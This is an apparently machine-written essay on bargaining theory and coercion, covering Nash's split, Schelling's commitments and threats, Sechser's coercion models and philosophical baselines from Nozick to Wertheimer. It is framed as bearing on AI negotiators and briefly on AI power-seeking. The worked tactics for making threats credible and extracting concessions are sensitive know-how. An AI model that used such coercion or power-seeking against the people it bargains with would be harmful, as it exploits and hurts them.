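# Threats and coercion in bargaining, and what they imply for AI negotiators

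## Deals, outside options and threats

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one where the players share an interest in cooperating but disagree about how to do it. Wage talks, house sales, peace treaties and out-of-court settlements are all examples. Since either side can refuse, the terms depend a lot on what each would have if the talks failed. A negotiator can do better by improving its own position in case of failure, for instance by lining up another buyer, or by worsening the other side's. Worsening the other side's position can amount to coercion, which means getting something from another party by threats or force, though philosophers disagree about where coercion begins. This question also matters for AI, because companies now build AI agents that can negotiate with people and with each other.

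### A supplier and a shop

Suppose a supplier and a shop can make a deal that gives them a combined profit of 100. Without a deal, the supplier can sell its goods elsewhere for a profit of 10, and the shop can stock another brand for a profit of 30. These profits are their outside options, what each party gets by leaving the negotiation and taking its best alternative. For now they are also the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if there is no deal. The two can differ because the disagreement point includes the effects of any threat that a party carries out.

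The supplier will accept nothing below 10 and the shop nothing below 30, so the supplier can get between 10 and 70 of the 100 they would make together. Both sides prefer any split between those limits to no deal, and these splits form the bargaining range. The range is 60 wide, which equals the gain from dealing, since the two could make 40 separately.

These numbers do not determine where in the range the deal will fall. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that if both parties know the limits, at any proposed price at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. If the supplier asks for 55, the shop knows the supplier would take 54 rather than nothing, and 53, and so on down. The supplier can reason about the shop in the same way.

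In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to select a single deal. He assumed two highly rational bargainers who have equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and he set three conditions for a solution. First, no other available deal should be better for both. Second, if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals are removed. Third, if the situation is the same for both sides, both should gain equally. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal.

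If x is the supplier's share, that product is (x − 10)(70 − x). It is largest when x is 40, where it equals 30 × 30 = 900. When x is 30 or 50, it is 20 × 40 or 40 × 20, which are both 800. So the supplier gets 40 and the shop gets 60, and each is 30 better off than with no deal.

When both sides count their gains in money, Nash's rule always amounts to splitting the gain equally. (Where people can only barter, the rule still picks a deal, but the two gains need not match.) Write V for the total, dS for what the supplier gets without a deal and dB for what the shop, as the buyer, gets without one. Then:

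supplier's share = dS + (V − dS − dB)/2 = (V + dS − dB)/2

With the numbers above this is (100 + 10 − 30)/2 = 40.

The equal split is a benchmark, but real bargainers often differ in patience or tolerance for risk. As Muthoo explains, the side that is better able to wait tends to get more, and so does the side that minds risk less. To hold out longer in wage talks, a union can build up a strike fund beforehand and an employer can build up stock. Margaret Thatcher had Britain's Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before the confrontation with the miners' union.

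### What moves the split

The supplier can raise its share by changing any of the three quantities in the formula.

| Situation | Total | Supplier without a deal | Shop without a deal | Supplier's share | Shop's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| A better delivery plan adds 20 to the total | 120 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| The supplier finds a better alternative buyer | 100 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
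| The supplier can cost the shop 20, at no cost to itself | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| The supplier can cost the shop 20, at a cost of 5 to itself | 100 | 5 | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

The better delivery plan helps both sides. Schelling called the search for such improvements the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining and distinguished it from the "distributional" aspect, where more for one side means less for the other.

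In the next two rows, a supplier who finds another buyer and a supplier who can wipe out 20 of the shop's profit end up with the same contract, with 50 for each side. Somebody who saw only the contract could not tell which had happened. If the talks fail, though, the supplier with another buyer gets 30 and the shop keeps its 30, while the supplier who carries out the harm leaves both sides with 10.

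Nash's 1950 paper left out harm of this kind because it covered only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. A threat in Nash's sense moves the disagreement point from which the parties then settle. Under the equal-split formula, such a threat benefits the party making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. The supplier gains half the difference between the two costs, which is why the last row shows a gain of 7.5.

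Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a different kind of threat, in which the threatener demands a particular outcome and is committed to doing damage if refused. The damage may hurt the threatener more than the victim. Suppose that harming the shop by 20 would cost the supplier 25. Under the formula, this threat is a bad idea because it would lower the supplier's share from 40 to 37.5. But if the supplier has bound itself to carry out the threat unless it gets 60, the shop must choose between 40 with a deal and 10 without one. If the shop believes this, it will agree to give the supplier 60.

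The effect of an outside option depends on whether chance could force the parties to take it. In Muthoo's main example, a woman called Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and a man called Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Suppose that a rise in the housing market might end their talks at any moment, after which she would make a profit of £3,000 by selling to someone else and he would gain £7,000 by buying another house. They can then agree only on a price between £53,000 and £63,000, and an equal split gives £58,000, as the formula does. Now suppose that there is no such risk, but Aruna holds a fixed offer of £59,000 from another buyer. That offer doesn't raise the price. Mohan would have paid £60,000 anyway, the equal split between £50,000 and £70,000, and he knows that she won't turn that down to take £59,000. Only an offer above £60,000 would change the price, and Mohan would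 then match it.

On this reasoning, if the supplier and the shop could get their alternatives of 10 and 30 only by choosing to leave the talks, they would split the 100 evenly, because each prefers 50 to its alternative. The formula suits talks that may collapse even if nobody chooses to walk out, and 10 and 30 are best understood as what each side has after that happens.

People also respond to the disagreement point less than the theory predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), people bargained against changing opponents, with randomly drawn payoffs for failing to agree. Both bargainers knew these payoffs and the amount to be shared. Subjects responded only about half as much as predicted, both to changes in their own disagreement payoff and to changes in their opponent's. If the supplier and the shop behaved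 like these subjects, an alternative buyer who raised the supplier's fallback from 10 to 30 would add about 5 to the supplier's share instead of the predicted 10. A simple model in which bargainers also care about the other person's payoff can account for the gap, but risk aversion does not.

In a later experiment, reported in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that subjects still under-responded to their disagreement payoffs when they had earned them rather than received them by random draw. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. It's less clear how far these results apply to threats, because someone whose fallback is low by chance may react quite differently from someone whose opponent is lowering it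 on purpose.

### Threats, promises and commitments

A threat is a declared intention to harm the other party if it does not comply, made to secure compliance. The supplier makes a threat if it says it will sell its goods below cost to the store across the street unless the shop accepts a 50–50 split, when doing so would cost the supplier 5 and the shop 20. A warning is a statement of what one would do anyway, for reasons other than influencing the listener. The supplier gives a warning, even if an unwelcome one, if it says that without a deal it will sell to the store across the street at the normal price because that is its best alternative.

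Schelling defined threats more narrowly, as concerning only acts that the threatener would plainly prefer not to carry out when the time came. On his account, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have reason to call them anyway. A supplier with a grudge, who would gladly pay 5 to see the shop lose 20, makes a threat in the ordinary sense but not in Schelling's. The ordinary sense is more useful for thinking about coercion, because the shop faces the same pressure whether or not the supplier has a grudge.

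A promise is a declared intention to benefit the other party if it complies. The supplier might promise free restocking in December if the shop signs at 45. The shop has to believe this, and a contract helps. Schelling noted that companies' legal "right" to be sued allows others to rely on their word. A threat also needs a promise, often unspoken, not to carry it out if the other party complies. The shop has no reason to give in if it expects the supplier to dump the goods regardless.

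A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of a negotiator's own later choices, so that others expect the negotiator to follow through. For example, the supplier could sign a contract to pay 60 to a third party if it ever accepts a share below 65. Accepting 64 would then leave it with 4, less than the 10 it can get elsewhere, so the shop has to choose between 35 with a deal and 30 without. Schelling based much of his account of bargaining power on moves like this.

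Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a threat or promise will be carried out. The supplier's threat to dump its goods may not be credible, because once the shop has refused, dumping them only reduces the supplier's own profit from 10 to 5. A shop that sees this may ignore the threat. Muthoo gives a starker example, in which a corrupt policeman catches a thief who has stolen a million dollars and threatens to report him. The thief knows that the policeman would earn nothing by reporting him. If both are equally impatient, they each get half a million, and a longer prison sentence would not raise the bribe. The harm someone can threaten is therefore a poor measure of what they can extract. One way to make a threat more credible is brinkmanship, which means pressing a demand by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

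Threats also differ in whether they aim to prevent an action or to bring one about. Threatening to end deliveries if the shop starts stocking a rival brand is deterrence. Halting deliveries until the shop agrees to pay more is compellence, a word Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Someone who deters can set the terms and wait, perhaps forever, while someone who compels usually has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. Compellence therefore needs a deadline and a clear idea of how much compliance is enough.

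### Where bargaining meets power

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, positions or influence that are useful for many different goals. It worries AI safety researchers because money, computing power and influence over people would help an AI system pursue almost any goal. Power-seeking and bargaining both involve the disagreement point, which is what happens to each side if the other refuses. A supplier that finds one more buyer for this month's goods improves its position in a single negotiation. If it buys the only cold-storage warehouse in the region, it improves its position in every later negotiation and may also worsen the shop's, without threatening anybody.

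The ability to do harm can work in the same way. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*. He distinguished it from brute force, which doesn't need the other side's agreement. A supplier that takes the money from the shop's till is using brute force. Coercion works through the victim's choice, so the victim must have something to lose and some way to avoid losing it.

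Writers disagree about where hard bargaining, which is seeking the best terms one can get by means generally accepted as legitimate, becomes coercion. Schelling's theory suggests that there may be no sharp boundary, because people use the power to bind themselves and to hurt others in ordinary commerce as well as in war. Other writers hold that coercion begins when a proposal would leave someone below a baseline, the situation with which one compares a proposal to decide whether it is a threat or an offer. The supplier's plan to dump its goods would then count as coercive because it would leave the shop with 10 instead of the 30 it could otherwise have had. Still others focus more on what the coercer does, such as the means it uses and the pressure it tries to exert, than on how the victim fares.

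An AI that is skilled at hard bargaining may also be skilled at coercion, because both require working out what the other side cannot bear to lose and making one's own position believable. However, a negotiator can do well by finding better deals and better alternatives, whereas coercion also requires the means to do harm and the willingness to use them.

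## The view that bargaining power is the power to bind oneself and to hurt

On one view, hard bargaining and coercion work in the same way. A negotiator wins when giving in is the other side's best remaining choice. According to Schelling, a negotiator can bring this about by giving up its own freedom to concede or by making refusal painful. The strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg similarly held that influencing someone's choice by threats is coercion, whether people call it blackmail or deterrence. He first made this argument in a 1959 lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968).

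### Binding oneself

In his 1956 essay, Schelling argued that when many deals would suit both sides, the advantage goes to whichever side can credibly bind itself. The supplier that must pay a third party if it accepts less than 65 gets 65, because the shop prefers the remaining 35 to the 30 it would get without a deal. The supplier thus gets more than the 40 it would have received from an equal split of the gain, without finding a new buyer or harming the shop.

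In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer likes the house because it is near his business. He could move the business so that the house really was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would gain nothing from the lower price. A better option is a bet in which he forfeits $5,000 to a third party if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, and the seller can see this. The buyer doesn't need to bluff, because the bet makes his limit real and it is easier to prove something true than something false.

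The tactic fails if both sides use it. If the shop has also bound itself to accept no less than 60, the two need 125 from a deal that brings in only 100. They make no deal, so the supplier is left with 10 and the shop with 30, and they lose the 60 they could have gained together. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each signing a final offer before the other's arrives. Fear of this outcome may keep both sides from committing, though each also has a reason to commit first.

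One way negotiators bind themselves in practice is by delegating. The supplier can send an agent who has no authority to go below 65, when the directors who could change that limit will not meet again for months. Schelling saw the same thing in American tariff talks, where the government could hold firm if Congress had fixed its terms by law, but might end up conceding if it was free to settle on any terms. An agent may also have incentives that the principal lacks. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

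Public pledges work by making retreat embarrassing. Union officials who want a wage of $2 but expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that the employer could easily pay $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would come back with much less. The officials can then truthfully tell the employer that they would lose their jobs if they settled for $1.60. This works only if the members know both what the officials demanded and what they got. An employer with no constituency of its own to make pledges to may therefore insist on secret talks.

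A negotiator with many other deals to make can stake its reputation on the current one. A union that bargains with dozens of employers can say that a concession to one would weaken its position with all the others, but an employer with a single plant can't make that argument. A negotiator can also stake its reputation with the other party, if the two will meet again and a concession now would make it look soft later.

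One weakness of penalties like the buyer's bet is that the other side can try to buy off the third party. The shop could point out to whoever holds the supplier's contract that if the shop refuses to give the supplier 65, there will be no deal and the contract will pay nothing. The holder might then agree to tear up the contract for a small fee, and the supplier would no longer be bound to hold out for 65. Schelling suggested making bets with so many people that it would be impractical to negotiate with them all.

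Commitments are also more credible if they rest on a principle. Few employers would believe that a union could not accept a wage below $2.07½, but a union can commit itself to a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce that number. The employer may try to argue that the commitment isn't binding, for instance by showing that the formula can be read in several ways. If the employer wants a concession, it should help the union explain why the concession is consistent with the principle.

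Schelling admitted that people have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the ways they do have are ambiguous or only sometimes available. We can work out what happens once the supplier has bound itself to 65, but we have to look at the laws, customs and institutions around the supplier and the shop to know whether either will manage to bind itself.

### How weakness can be strength

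If bargaining power comes from having no choice, then money, intelligence and self-control can be handicaps. In Schelling's example, a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that can't collect taxes may receive foreign aid that a better-run government would not. An agency can spend its annual budget early in the year so that its need for more money becomes urgent, a tactic the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency".

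In each case, the weak party leaves the other with the last chance to avoid a bad outcome. A driver who is going too fast to stop forces the other driver to give way, if the other driver sees this in time. But the tactic works only on somebody who would suffer from the outcome or cares about it, so a householder who doesn't mind blood on the porch will keep the $10.

Weakness can also protect people from threats. A secret ballot, for example, helps protect voters from coercion because they cannot prove how they voted, though this also makes it harder for them to sell their votes.

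### The power to hurt

A supplier that insists on 65 or nothing threatens only to walk away. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling turned to threats to do damage. He argued that the power to hurt can achieve things that brute force can't. An officer can knock a man unconscious by force, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and stops hurting when he complies. Two armies' strengths may also cancel each other out, while two countries that can hurt each other both keep that power.

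Successful coercion has much in common with a successful sale. The coercer must find out what the victim values and fears, and the victim must understand what the coercer wants. Their interests can't be wholly opposed, because the victim must lose less by complying than by suffering the harm, and the coercer must prefer compliance to the victim's suffering. Schelling wrote that "coercion requires finding a bargain." A kidnapper and a family both prefer a ransom and a live hostage to no ransom and a dead one, so they have a bargaining range, as the supplier and the shop do.

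When a threat works, nobody has to carry it out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but the threat of violence made the Danes submit. The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to how much coercion has taken place.

Threats are often easy to carry out as well. In his original preface to the book, reprinted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling observed that destroying is easier than creating. A house that took years of labour to build can burn down in an hour, for the price of a box of matches.

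Ordinary negotiations offer many opportunities for threats. In the 1956 essay, Schelling discussed two countries negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars. One may threaten to raise an unrelated tariff, purely as a punishment, unless it gets its way on cheese. If the other country's delegates have no authority to discuss anything but cheese and cars, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. Schelling also built a pair of simple games in which neither player can usefully threaten the other when the games are played separately. When they are played together, either player can extort a concession in one game by threatening to spoil the other game.

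These examples support the idea that coercion and bargaining share one logic, because the power to hurt also depends on commitment. Ellsberg noted that threats are inherently hard to believe, since carrying one out usually harms whoever made it. A supplier that threatens to dump its goods therefore has to bind itself beforehand, for instance by staking its reputation or handing the decision to an agent who will not bear the cost.

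A party can also divide its threat into steps small enough that it would be willing to carry out each one. Landlords who want a tenant to leave usually turn off the water and electricity and wait, rather than throw the family's furniture into the street. Schelling gives the example of President Truman's response to de Gaulle in June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Truman stopped issuing American supplies to the French army, which could not do without them, and it withdrew.

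### Threats as a choice of disagreement point

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe Nash's 1953 treatment of threats as a two-stage procedure. Each side first declares what it will do if the talks fail, and together these declarations set the disagreement point. The sides then agree on the plan that gives them the most in total and share the gain over that point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reports that Nash proved the sides in his two-player game reach exactly one disagreement point if each picks its best threat against the other's.

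In the equal-split formula, (V + dS − dB)/2, only the difference between the two fallbacks, dS and dB, matters for a given total V. As *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021) points out, one player therefore wants to make that difference as large as possible and the other wants to make it as small as possible. Suppose that carrying out a threat would cost the supplier s and the shop b. Then:

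new share = (V + (dS − s) − (dB − b))/2 = old share + (b − s)/2

The threat therefore raises the supplier's share whenever b is larger than s. Suppose the supplier can spend 5 to cut the shop's fallback from 30 to 0. Spending the 5 would lower its own fallback from 10 to 5, so its share becomes (100 + 5 − 0)/2 = 52.5. Without the threat it would get 40. The gain of 12.5 is half the difference between the shop's loss of 30 and the supplier's cost of 5. The two reach a deal, so the supplier never has to spend the 5 or cut the shop's fallback.

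The shop may have threats of its own. If it can spend 4 to cost the supplier 10, it wins back 3, half the difference between those amounts, and the supplier's share falls to 49.5. This moves the contract back towards the middle. But if the talks collapse and both sides carry out their threats, the supplier will lose 5 and the shop will lose 4, whereas without the threats they would have made 10 and 30.

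Sometimes the ability to threaten is hard to see. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which the first player picks a row, the second picks a column, and each cell lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The best total is 3, and neither player can guarantee itself more than 0 by acting alone. Nash's solution still gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, rather than 1.5 each, because if the first player picks the top row, it finishes 1 ahead of the second whichever column the second picks.

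Kohlberg and Neyman extend the method to many players and apply it to a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The regulator contributes only permission, but the position is worth about 25 per cent of everything the others produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions together are worth 42 per cent. If either one's approval is enough, the figure drops to 8.5 per cent, because people can go to the other.

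A regulator who refuses for no good reason may risk punishment. If the expected punishment equals a fraction c of the lost output, the value of the regulator's position is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment worth half of the lost output would reduce the regulator's 25 per cent to about 6 per cent, even if no regulator ever carried out a threat and was punished.

In Schelling's theory, the threatener also commits itself to a particular demand, so its own costs matter much less. A driver may threaten to smash a new car into someone else's old one, and the threat works if the other driver believes it. The table shows what the supplier would get with and without such a commitment.

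| | Supplier can do no harm | Supplier can spend 5 to cut the shop's 30 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides split the gain equally | 40 | 52.5 |
| Only the supplier can commit itself to a final demand | just under 70 | just under 100 |

The supplier's share rises by 12.5 if it can hurt the shop, by almost 30 if it can commit itself, and by almost 60 if it can do both. The bottom row shows upper limits, which assume that the shop believes everything the supplier says and will accept a tiny gain.

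Threats in Nash's theory can also be hard to believe, since it requires both sides to carry out threats they would rather drop once the talks have failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that this is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts.

### Why strong coercers fail

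Powerful states often fail to get what they want through coercion, which suggests that bargaining power depends on more than the ability to do harm and to commit. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin examined 15 prominent cases in which the United States tried to coerce another government. Cebul reports that they found no complete successes, and more failures than partial successes.

One reason is that the target may doubt the threatener's promise to do no harm if the target complies. Schelling thought such promises were easier to make credible in deterrence, because each day that the other side stays put and nobody shoots confirms them. Someone who demands that an enemy retreat a mile has to convince the enemy that a demand for a second mile won't follow, and ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

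The shop would have this worry too if it had to renew its contract every month. Under the supplier's threat, it gets 47.5 a month instead of 60. If it refuses and the supplier carries out the threat, it gets nothing that month. But if the refusal convinces the supplier to stop making threats, the shop gains 12.5 in every later month and recovers its loss by the fourth of those months. A shop that expects repeated demands may therefore refuse terms it would accept if it expected a single demand.

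Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models how coercers choose their demands. A coercer wants part of something that the target owns, and the target can hand it over or fight. The winner of a war takes everything, but the fighting harms both sides. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and the target would suffer damage worth 20 in a war. Fighting is then worth 30 to the target on average, so it will give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. A coercer that knows this demands 70 and gets it. A stronger coercer would demand more and get that too, so strength affects the size of the demand but not its chance of success.

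A coercer that is unsure how much the target will bear may demand less than the target would give up. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the target is tough and war would cost it only 10, and a 70 per cent chance that it is weak and war would cost it 20. A tough target will give up at most 60, and a weak one at most 70. War would also cost the coercer 20, so fighting is worth 30 to it. If the coercer demands 60, it gets 60 for certain. If it demands 70, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting 70 and a 30 per cent chance of war, for an average of 58, so it demands 60.

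Now take a stronger coercer, which would win 60 per cent of the time and pay only 10 for a war, while war would cost a tough target 15 and a weak one 30. The safe demand is now 75 and the risky one is 90. The risky demand brings in 78 on average, so this coercer takes the risk and ends up at war three times in ten. It fails more often than the weaker coercer and still does better on average. In general, the coercer makes the risky demand if the chance of meeting a tough target is below this value:

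(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

This is 25 per cent for the weaker coercer and 37.5 per cent for the stronger one. Threats should therefore succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers demand less from them.

Sechser then adds the possibility of a second dispute, in which the coercer can use what it learned from the first. Suppose both sides count the second dispute at half the value of the first, and the weaker coercer is again making the demands. A weak target that gives in reveals its weakness and will face a demand for 70 next time. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 60. So the weak target will give up at most 65 in the first dispute, instead of 70. A coercer that could convincingly promise to make no further demands would get the full 70.

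Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's attempt to coerce Finland in 1939. To protect Leningrad against a German attack, Stalin demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, the use of Finnish ports and several islands. His negotiators tried to find out how much the Finns would accept, at one point going over a map and asking whether they would give up this or that island. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate, though they did make counteroffers. Stalin softened some of his demands but conceded little, because he was sure that Finland would not dare to resist. The Soviet Union invaded on November 30. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had died.

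An earlier paper, *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010), uses the same crisis to illustrate a different reason for failure. A country that gives in to a threat damages its reputation, and a coercer can make up for this by demanding less or by offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong coercers tend to underestimate this damage and so offer too little. The Finnish case fits both explanations, and it is hard to tell from one crisis whether Stalin took a reasonable gamble or misread his opponent. Sechser concludes that both sides pressed their positions too far.

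He also points to a database of 210 coercive episodes between 1918 and 2001, and to evidence that states with an advantage in nuclear weapons fail more often when they make threats. These patterns fit the model but don't prove it, because strong states may also pick harder fights. The model also leaves out counteroffers and assumes that a target will accept anything slightly better than war. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse, people often turn down offers they find unfair, even though they then get nothing. A shop might likewise refuse 35 and take 30 instead if the supplier is keeping 65.

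*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, goes further and argues that making a threat more credible can make it harder to assure the target that it won't be punished if it complies. A coercer that builds up its forces, brings in allies and stirs up its public looks more likely to attack if the target refuses, but also if it complies. Coercers may also tie several demands to one punishment, so the target may doubt that meeting one demand will end it. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders believed that giving way over nuclear weapons would bring them no relief from sanctions, because other countries were also demanding an end to apartheid.

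In 1941, Japan responded to the American oil embargo by offering concessions, and President Roosevelt twice answered with new conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did and went to war against a much stronger country.

Criminals face the same problem. In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid. Many saw no reason to think paying would get their files back, and they were right, since the hackers made little effort to restore them. Some victims probably had backups or didn't know how to pay, so distrust may not be the only reason so few paid.

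Schelling himself corrected the view that bargaining power is the power to bind oneself and to hurt. He pointed out that a coercer must also give assurance, so it has to bind itself both to do harm if the target refuses and to refrain if the target complies. *Contra Schelling* objects more broadly that his approach rests on a Cold War assumption that power is decisive. It argues that countries now depend on each other in so many overlapping ways that even the strongest can no longer coerce the others as effectively.

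### What the theory leaves out

This theory can't tell us which moves are wrong. Under Nash's formula, a supplier can gain as much by threatening the shop as by finding a better buyer. Kohlberg and Neyman call it corruption when a regulator sells permission, but that judgement doesn't come from the theory. The same calculation would assign the same value to a regulator who withheld approval for good reasons.

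Schelling called the exploitation of the power to hurt "vicious diplomacy", and he thought it uglier than the straightforward use of force. In the 1956 essay, however, he simply lists immorality with illegality and the victim's stubbornness as things that make extortion difficult. He also pointed out that courts use the power to hurt when they punish criminals to discourage crime, and most people would not object to that. To explain why a racketeer who threatens a shopkeeper does wrong and a judge who threatens the racketeer does not, one needs to know what the person making each threat has a right to do and what the person threatened has a right to keep.

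## The view that coercion begins when a proposal leaves someone below a baseline

Many philosophers distinguish threatening the shop from finding a better buyer by comparing what happens if the shop refuses with a baseline. The baseline is where the shop would have been, or should have been, without the proposal. An offer improves the recipient's situation relative to the baseline, and a threat worsens it. On the most common version of this view, threats can coerce but offers can't.

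The wording of a proposal doesn't show whether it is a threat or an offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". On this view, a proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A passer-by who refuses a robber gets hurt, and people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package is no worse off than before, so the salesman is making an offer.

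By this standard, the supplier's plan to dump its goods is a threat. Promising the shop free restocking in December if it signs wouldn't turn the threat into an offer, because refusing would still leave the shop worse off.

### Nozick's conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in a 1969 essay on coercion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, one person coerces another if and only if:

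1. the coercer aims to keep the target from doing something;
2. the coercer communicates a claim to the target;
3. according to the claim, if the target does the thing, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to the target than not doing it;
4. the target finds the claim credible;
5. the target does not do the thing;
6. part of the target's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

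Here the supplier wants to keep the shop from refusing a 50–50 split. If the shop believes the threat and signs to avoid it, the supplier has coerced the shop, even if the supplier was bluffing. If the shop refuses, the supplier has only attempted coercion. If the shop ignores the threat and signs because it thinks 50 is fair, the sixth condition fails. The account does not cover physical force; Schelling likewise distinguished brute force from coercion.

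Nozick also required that defying the threat would leave the target worse off. A teaching handout on his essay, *Coercion* (2026), describes his example of a listener who says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The speaker may well stop talking, but carrying on would only mean going unheard, so Nozick did not count this as coercion. He measured "worse off" against the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

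### When the two baselines conflict

"Expected" behavior can mean what people usually do or what morality requires of them. The two usually match. For example, people don't usually shoot strangers for keeping their wallets, and morality forbids it. In Nozick's best-known cases, the two differ.

In one case, a drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20. One day he says he will sell it only if the addict also beats somebody up. In another, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The table also includes a variant of the drug case in which the man making the demand has never supplied the addict before.

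| Who makes the proposal | If the recipient refuses | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what morality requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual drug supplier | No dose | Worse, so a threat | No worse, so an offer |
| A new drug supplier | No dose | No worse, so an offer | No worse, so an offer |
| The slave owner | A beating | No worse, so an offer | Worse, so a threat |

The moral column assumes that the suppliers ought not to sell the drug at all. Nozick thought that both the usual supplier and the slave owner were making threats, so he could not use the same baseline for both. As Zimmerman (1981) explains in *Coercive Wage Offers*, Nozick instead used whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The addict prefers the normal course of events, in which he gets his dose for $20, and the slave prefers the moral one, in which nobody beats him.

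It isn't obvious why preferences should matter only when the baselines conflict. The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed that they should matter in every case. But then an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Nozick's solution avoids this result because normal practice and morality both allow the company to charge.

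The new supplier is a harder case for Nozick, who thought the supplier was only making an offer that the addict could not refuse. Brunk (1979), in *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea*, disagrees, because the supplier is using the addict's situation to demand something that nobody has a right to demand. He compares the supplier to the only pharmacist in an isolated town, who will sell insulin to a dying diabetic only in exchange for the diabetic's entire estate. If the pharmacist asked the ordinary price, the diabetic would have just as little choice, but Brunk would not call that coercion.

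### Frankfurt's merchant

Harry Frankfurt objects to Nozick with the example of a merchant who raises the price of meat. His customers normally pay less, so if they refuse to pay more, they end up worse off than in the normal course of events. By Nozick's standard the merchant seems to be threatening them, although he is only making them a worse offer.

Frankfurt proposed comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the proposer had not intervened. If the butcher had never approached his customers, they would have had no meat from him, so his refusal to sell at the old price takes nothing from them. Likewise, a supplier that raises its price isn't threatening a shop that can still stock another brand and make 30.

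By this baseline alone, the addict's usual drug supplier wouldn't be coercing him either, since without the supplier the addict would have no dose. Frankfurt therefore held that refusing someone a benefit can be a threat if the person refusing has the other in his power. According to a second handout from the same course, *Coercion* (2026), this requires that the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid becoming significantly worse off, and faces an unfair or improper price. The drug supplier meets all three conditions, but a butcher with a competitor next door doesn't meet the first.

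The condition about price reintroduces a moral judgment, because we can't tell whether a butcher is taking improper advantage without some idea of what he may properly charge. Zimmerman argues that a threat needn't involve any such wrong. He borrows the case of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give and may be asking for something that justice requires, but Zimmerman still considers the threat coercive.

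Frankfurt also distinguished between making a threat and coercing someone. In his view, a threat coerces only if it works through a desire that the victim can't control, as when somebody with a pathological terror of bees will do anything to avoid a sting. People who hand over their wallets because they judge it the most reasonable thing to do have still made a choice and are responsible for it. This distinction may help in deciding whom to blame for what they did under pressure. But it implies that a shopkeeper who pays a racketeer after calmly working out that a fire would cost more has not been coerced, and most people would say he has.

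### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard starting point for later work. In his account, a proposal is coercive when it threatens to leave the target worse off than they have a right to be and the target has no acceptable alternative to giving in.

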